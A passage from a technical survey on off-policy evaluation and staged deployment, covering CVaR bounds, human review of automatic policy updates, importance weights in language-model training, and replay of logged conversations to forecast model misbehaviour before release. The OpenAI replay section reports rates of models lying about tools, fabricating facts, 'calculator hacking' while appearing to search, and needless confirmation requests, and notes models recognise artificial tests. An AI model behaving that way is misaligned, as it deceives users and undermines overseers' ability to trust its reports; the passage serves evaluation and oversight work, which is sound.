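Even when harm isn't recorded separately, the distribution of returns can reveal a problem that the average doesn't. Suppose one treatment policy scores 70 every day, while another scores 80 on 19 days out of 20 and 10 on the remaining day. The second has the higher average, 76.5 against 70. But the average over the worst 5% of days, called the *conditional value at risk* or CVaR, is 10 for the second and 70 for the first.

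Chandak, Niekum and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation*, estimate the whole distribution from another policy's log. For each level x, they add up the weights of the episodes with a return of x or less:

F̂(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ × [1 if Gᵢ ≤ x, otherwise 0]

This is ordinary importance sampling with "the return was at most x" as the outcome, so it is unbiased for every x. The estimated distribution also gives the median, variance and CVaR, though those estimates can be biased. In the ten recorded visits used earlier, the failures have a total weight of 4.625, so the estimated probability of failure under the updated policy is 0.46. Weighted importance sampling gives 0.35, and the true rate is 0.29.

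The bounds come from confidence intervals for F at a few chosen levels, with the error rate divided among them. F never decreases as x rises, so these intervals also limit its values at all the levels in between. Together they form a band that contains the whole true distribution with the stated probability. The worst distribution that fits inside the band gives a lower bound on the mean, the median or the CVaR, and these bounds all hold at once.

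In simulations of diabetes treatment, recommendation and navigation, the bounds on the mean were competitive with a method designed only for the mean. Bounds on the CVaR and the variance needed more data than bounds on the median because they depend heavily on rare episodes, and the worst 5% of a log equivalent to 400 episodes contains only about 20.

The method can also allow for a change in conditions. If the owners assume that F will shift by no more than ε at any level, they widen the band by ε in both directions. With ε = 0.05, however, the worst 5% of episodes could all have the lowest possible return, so the lower bound on the CVaR is uninformative. If conditions change smoothly, Chandak and colleagues instead forecast F at each level and use the wild bootstrap to compute bounds. In their simulated recommender, bounds that ignored fast change were badly wrong, while the forecast bounds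 were more accurate but wider.

### Staged deployment at Facebook

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) warns that reinforcement-learning algorithms can settle on a poor policy without any diagnostic sign. One precaution is to test an update in stages, first on recorded data and then on a small group of users. *Horizon* (Gauci, Conti and colleagues, 2018) describes the platform Facebook built to train policies for tasks such as sending notifications.

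Horizon logs each action with its probability and records several separate outcomes instead of a single reward. Developers choose how to weight these outcomes when they train a policy, and the platform can estimate the new policy's effect on each one. Developers can therefore check whether a gain in the combined reward comes with a loss in one of its parts. Horizon automatically runs five off-policy estimators as part of training, including importance sampling, doubly robust methods and MAGIC. A separate tool checks whether the task makes sense as a reinforcement-learning problem, for example whether the actions affect what happens next.

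The first policy typically learns from the records of an older system that doesn't use reinforcement learning. It then handles a fraction of the traffic, and later versions learn from the records it produces. Facebook retrained its models daily, each time starting from the previous day's model. In an online test on push notifications, the new system at first did about as well as the old one, then overtook it as it learned from its own data.

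That test compared a fixed system with one that was updated every day. It is good evidence for the learning process as a whole, but it doesn't certify any single day's policy. A fault introduced on day 30 could still do damage that day. A platform that wants protection from this has to repeat the checks for each update.

Trying an update on a small share of visits first limits the damage if it is worse than the current policy. Suppose the website gives an update 5% of its 4,000 weekly visits, and the update lowers the success rate by 0.10. The website would lose about 20 correct answers that week, instead of the 400 it would lose if every visit used the update, and a comparison with the other visits would detect the drop about 87% of the time. This stage can also reveal hidden causes and wrong propensities that may have distorted the offline test. It is much less useful for detecting rare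 harms, because 200 visits will almost never contain one, or problems that appear only when everyone uses the new policy, such as an overloaded tutor.

### What a reviewer needs, and who should keep the log

Thomas and colleagues want an algorithm's users, who know the field, to define undesirable behaviour before the test, and its designers to ensure that the algorithm stays within those limits. The recommendations below for reviewing individual updates are inferences from the failures described so far, and these papers did not test them.

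A reviewer should see more than "passed" or "failed". The report on each update should include:

- the candidate's lower bound and the baseline's upper bound, for return and for each type of harm
- the number of recorded harms behind each estimate, so that "no increase found" isn't confused with "no cases in the log"
- the effective sample size and average weight, overall and for groups that need protection
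- how often the new policy would take each action, compared with the current one
- the most heavily weighted episodes
- any change to the reward, the harm measures or the test since the last update
- how many earlier candidates failed, and whether their tests used the same episodes

The last item matters because a team that keeps submitting slightly worse policies will probably have one pass by chance eventually. The reviewer should be able to block an update that has passed, but should have to record a reason before approving one that has failed.

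The test also depends on who can alter the log. Ozisik and Thomas showed that, for several such tests, a single invented episode can void the guarantee. The team that trains the policy therefore shouldn't be able to edit the test episodes, or read them before it submits a candidate. The software that chooses each action should record the action's propensity at the same time. Chandak and colleagues warn that reconstructing propensities afterwards can bias SPIN's estimates and let more bad updates through. A separate team, or an outside auditor for high-stakes systems, could keep the records and run the test. Whoever runs it would need a working copy of the candidate to calculate its action probabilities, and should check that the policy released is the one tested.

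Keeping full records also carries risks. Chandak and colleagues note that SPIN does not protect the privacy or security of its data, which often describe people. Most reviewers need only the summary figures and a few episodes with names removed.

No one can review every update to a system that changes every two hours. People could instead approve the test and its limits in advance, let small updates through automatically, and examine any update that changes the action probabilities by more than a set amount. They would also have to limit the total change since the last human review. Otherwise, if each update could raise the share of hints by up to one percentage point, the website could go from 20% to 70% hints in 50 updates, or just over four days, without any human review.

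## Estimating a language model's performance from recorded interactions

Developers who keep updating a language model can log its conversations, but those logs are hard to reweight because every reply contains hundreds or thousands of small random choices. Developers can avoid reweighting by giving the recorded conversations to the new model and grading what it writes.

### Every token is an action

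A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and the software picks one at random. If we count one reply as an episode, the situation is the prompt plus the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the propensity is the probability with which the software picked it. If we instead treat the whole reply as a single action, the weight is still the product of the tokens' ratios, because the reply's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

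Suppose the logarithms of the tokens' ratios are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. A σ of 0.02 means the two models' probabilities for a token typically differ by about 2%. For a reply of T tokens, the logarithm of the weight has variance Tσ², and the effective sample size is exp(−Tσ²) times the number of replies.

| Tokens in the reply | Effective share, σ = 0.02 | Effective share, σ = 0.1 |
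|---|---|---|
| 20 | 99% | 82% |
| 100 | 96% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 67% | 0.005% |
| 10,000 | 1.8% | Practically zero |

With 1,000 tokens and σ = 0.1, the median weight is about 0.007, and half of the total weight comes from the roughly one in 1,300 replies with the largest weights. Real tokens vary less regularly than this. Many are almost fully determined by the preceding text and have a ratio close to 1, while a few have very different probabilities under the two models.

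The software often adjusts the model's probabilities before it picks a token. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, sampling at a "temperature" of 0.5 squares them and rescales the results to sum to 1, which gives 0.94 and 0.06. The propensities to record are these adjusted probabilities. Some settings also exclude unlikely tokens, which removes support for any model that would use them.

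### Two programs that disagree about the same model

Off-policy weights are already common in reinforcement learning for language models. One reason is that the training software updates the model several times on each batch of its replies, so the later updates use replies from an older version of the model.

The other reason is a propensity error. Developers usually generate replies with one program, built for speed, and calculate the updates with another. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) showed that the two can give different probabilities even when they load the same model. For some tokens, one program gave a probability of 1 and the other 0. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) also reports differences of up to 1.0 for extreme tokens, although the average difference is small. *Beyond Precision* (2026) explains that computers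 round intermediate results, so programs that add the same numbers in a different order get slightly different answers. Yao and colleagues also found that vLLM, the sampling program they used, did not directly return the adjusted probabilities it sampled from, so they had to patch it.

*Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates the two problems with two ratios. Suppose the sampling program picked a token with probability 0.50, and the training program gives that token 0.45 for the same model and 0.54 after an update. The mismatch ratio is 0.45 / 0.50 = 0.9, the update ratio is 0.54 / 0.45 = 1.2, and their product, 1.08, corrects for both problems. However, it corrects only for the choice of that token, not for the choice of the tokens before it, which also came from the sampling program.

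### Weights that make training stable

Multiplying the ratios over the whole reply would correct for the earlier tokens, but the estimate would have the variance shown in the table. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes token ratios and whole-reply ratios as the two ends of a trade-off between bias and variance. It proposes a cumulative ratio, much like per-decision importance sampling, but by the last token of a long reply this ratio is again the product over the whole reply.

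Most training methods accept some bias instead. One option, *truncated importance sampling*, is to cap the weights. *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems*, a conference paper on the same work as Yao and colleagues' post, reports that truncation stabilises training even when the sampling program uses a heavily compressed copy of the model. *Beyond Precision* found that truncating weights, or dropping samples with extreme weights, sometimes only delayed the collapse of training, and it recommends adjusting the learning rate.

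Group Sequence Policy Optimization, or GSPO, which Zheng and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses the whole reply but takes the geometric mean of its ratios, as *HISPO* (2026) sets out:

s = (ρ₁ × ρ₂ × … × ρ_T)^(1/T)

Taking the T-th root makes the weights nearly equal. In the example with 1,000 tokens and σ = 0.1, a reply that is 148 times as likely under the new model gets a GSPO weight of 1.005. Nearly all the weights lie between 0.985 and 1.005, so the effective sample size is over 99.99% of the number of replies. An estimate of the new model's performance with these weights would be almost the same as the old model's plain average.

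Truncation fails differently as an estimator, because it can make the estimate far too low. If every reply in that example earned a reward of 1, importance sampling with whole-reply weights capped at 2 would estimate the new model's average reward as 0.16 instead of 1.

Neither method is meant to estimate performance. GSPO's training objective is the average over replies of

min( s × A, clip(s, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

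where clip keeps s within the stated range and A is the reply's *advantage*, its reward compared with the average for several replies to the same prompt. Once s reaches 1 + ε for a good reply, the objective gives no further credit for making that reply more likely, which limits how far one batch can move the model. At the start of an update every s is 1 if there is no mismatch, and the advantages within each group add up to zero. The objective is therefore zero whether the model solves 10% of the problems or 90%. A rising objective is no evidence of how well the model performs.

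GSPO's importance weights may not be what makes it work. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) removed them, kept the clipping, and got learning curves that mostly overlapped with the originals. The test was preliminary and used one model on mathematical problems.

The same weights do provide useful warnings during training. Swift's *training inference mismatch* page, in the documentation for a model-training toolkit, lists the effective sample size, the mean weight (ideally 1), the share of samples truncated or dropped, and measures of how far the two programs' probabilities diverge. Developers can log these without applying any correction. A falling effective sample size or a growing truncated share suggests that the samples no longer represent the model being trained. The reader has to know which weights the figures describe, because in the example above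 the figures for GSPO's weights would look normal even though the whole-reply weights had failed.

### Reweighting replies to compare models

*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) tested whole-reply weights for evaluation on five policies, using 4,961 prompts from the public comparison site Chatbot Arena. The test treated a GPT-5 model's scores as the truth, so it measures agreement with that model rather than with people. Weighted importance sampling ranked pairs of policies correctly only 38% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

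Part of the trouble was the propensities, which Landesberg and Narayan calculated by feeding the recorded replies back through the models. The effective sample size was 26% for a policy meant to be a copy of the logging policy, when it should have been 100%. Random errors of about 4% in each token's probability would be enough to cause that in 1,000-token replies.

Landesberg and Narayan then smoothed the weights, which raised the effective sample size from below 1% to above 80%, but ranking accuracy reached only 47%. Making weights more even always raises the effective sample size, but it can also remove the correction. If all the weights are equal, the estimate is just the logging policy's average. Landesberg and Narayan attribute the low accuracy to poor coverage. They defined a region of typical replies that contains 90% of what a new policy writes, and for the policies that really differed,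 only 19% to 49% of the logged replies fell inside it. By their formula, though, coverage that low raises the minimum standard error by a factor of about two at most. The rest of the loss must come from differences between the policies within the typical region, or from the bad propensities.

Generating new replies from each policy and scoring them worked far better and put 94% of pairs in the right order. Adding the weighted log through a doubly robust estimator didn't improve on this. Landesberg and Narayan think reweighting may still be practical for short outputs, near-copies and choices between tools.

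New replies need new scores, and a cheap automatic judge can be wrong in ways that depend on which model wrote the replies. In the same study, ordinary 95% intervals around raw judge scores contained the true value in none of 50 runs. The study used a small sample of expensive scores to fit a correction, then checked it on a few expensive scores for each new policy. The correction passed this check for three of the policies but failed for a deliberately unhelpful one, whose corrected score was 0.31 too high.

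*OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) estimates a new model's performance when people have scored only an older model's replies. Automatic judges score the new model's replies. The method then estimates the judges' average error from the old replies, giving more weight to those that resemble the new ones in meaning. It doesn't require token probabilities, but it assumes that the judges make similar errors on similar replies. In estimates of how often people preferred GPT-4's replies to those of other models, its typical error was 0.049, compared with 0.086 when all old replies counted equally and 0.088 for a doubly robust estimator. With a simpler measure of similarity, the doubly robust estimator did as well or better in two of four comparisons. That estimator's weights came from a classifier, so these results don't show how well it would perform with recorded token probabilities.

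Users' own ratings can also be biased if users choose the model. If experts prefer a stronger model and are also harder to please, that model may get worse ratings for better answers. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (2026) treats a factor like expertise as a hidden common cause of model choice and ratings, and addresses it by adding data from a randomised experiment.

### Replaying recorded conversations

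Replay extends this approach to conversations. The developers cut off a recorded conversation after one of the user's messages and have the new model write the next reply, which a grader then scores. Because the new model wrote the reply, the developers don't have to reweight the score, even if the old model would never have written that reply.

The user never sees the new model's reply, so replay can't show whether the user would have accepted it, argued or left. The earlier replies also still come from the old model. Suppose a language model tutors students on the arithmetic website in two replies. The old model's first reply leaves 40% of students stuck, and the new model's would leave 20% stuck. The new model's second reply helps 50% of stuck students and 90% of the others. Even with a perfect grader, replaying second replies in old conversations gives an estimate of 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 ×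 0.9 = 0.74 for the share of students helped, but in use the new model would help 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.82.

Replay can also separate the effect of an update from a change in what users ask. Suppose the old model misbehaved in 20 of every 100,000 replies last month and the new one in 30 this month. If replaying the old model on this month's conversations gives a rate of 35 per 100,000, the update lowered the rate by 5 and the change in conversations raised it by 15. Developers only have to keep the old model and pay for the extra replies.

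### OpenAI's forecasts and what happened after release

OpenAI has started to use replay before releasing models, according to a post on the Alignment Forum. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) compares forecasts from replay with rates measured after release. It uses about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four GPT-5 models between August 2025 and March 2026, and tracks 20 kinds of misbehaviour, some refined from an OpenAI post of December 2025. The same automatic graders scored the replayed and the real replies. For GPT-5.4, the team revised its forecasts after the release but froze them before looking at the outcomes.

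These are five of the 20 categories, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first three forecasts moved in the right direction and the last two in the wrong direction. The forecast for calculator hacking, which means using the browser as a calculator while appearing to search the web, was too low by a factor of 21.

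Across three releases, 13 rates of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, while OpenAI's usual test, a set of prompts that had caused trouble before, predicted seven. Replay had less of an advantage over assuming that each rate would stay the same. It was closer for 11 of GPT-5.4's 20 categories, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66), so the study's main hypothesis failed. Replay was closer in eight of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but nobody knows in advance which categories those will be. In a second planned comparison, replay did better than the troublesome prompts (p = 0.047), but Williams and colleagues say this result isn't confirmatory because they corrected an error after seeing the outcomes.

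Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations, which removes any difference between old and new conversations. Most of the largest errors remained, so they came from the replay setup, which used different sampling software from the live service and imperfect copies of its tools. With a perfect setup, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers say they have since fixed the software difference.

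Comparing the forecast with the outcome can't expose a faulty grader, because the same grader produced both figures. If it wrongly flagged one reply in 50,000, it would add 2 cases per 100,000 to both, and the observed rate for self-harm was only 3.7 per 100,000. A replay of one million conversations will also probably miss a catastrophe that happens once in ten million.

Models can often recognise artificial tests, a weakness that replay avoids. A detector classified 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and at least 98.9% of every group of conventional tests.

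Outsiders don't have OpenAI's logs, so Sheahan and Carroll (*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, 2026) replayed about 100,000 public conversations from 2023 and 2024 to forecast misbehaviour. The forecasts were within a factor of about three on average for recent models. Errors were about 37 times as large for the misbehaviour most closely tied to tools and long tasks, which those short chats rarely include.

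### When the model uses tools

An agent that edits files or buys things changes what it will see next, so replaying a single reply isn't enough to estimate its performance. Running an untested agent on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second model imitate the tools in about 120,000 recorded coding sessions by OpenAI employees. The simulator had access to the original session, a copy of the code from that time, past tool results and read-only network services. Given a real and a simulated session, a detector mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5% of the time, up from 11.6% without these aids. The simulations were therefore hard to tell from real sessions, but the agent may still misbehave at a different rate in them.

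Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, learn a simulator from the logs alone. The simulator generates what the agent sees, the agent acts on it, and the two steps repeat. Liu and colleagues report that it ranks agents correctly on several multi-turn tasks. The method steers the simulation towards situations in which the new agent's likely actions match recorded ones. It leaves out the old agent's action probabilities, which they treat as unknown, and this can distort the environment by making what the agent sees depend on what it will do next. Suppose a click leads equally often to a page with one button and to a page with ten, and both agents choose among the ten at random. At full strength, the steering would make the one-button page ten times as likely as the other, because the agent's next action there is certain.

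Treating only the large decisions as actions keeps the weights manageable. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) evaluates which tool and which style a deployed health coach should use at each turn, and leaves the wording to the language model. The pilot had only 23 sessions, and the researchers had to reconstruct the propensities, which for the choice of tool were off by about 16 percentage points on average. They don't claim an unbiased estimate for whole conversations. A developer could do better by choosing the tool at random and recording the probabilities used, but an update to the model that writes the text would still change the value of each choice.

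None of these works uses off-policy estimates to monitor a model that keeps learning while in use, and a limited search of research from 2025 and 2026 found no published system that does. Code completion looks like the easiest place to start. At σ = 0.1, a log of 20-token suggestions keeps 82% of its effective size, and updating the model every two hours may well produce a smaller σ. The programmer's decision to accept or reject each suggestion is also a real reward, so the estimate wouldn't depend on a grader.
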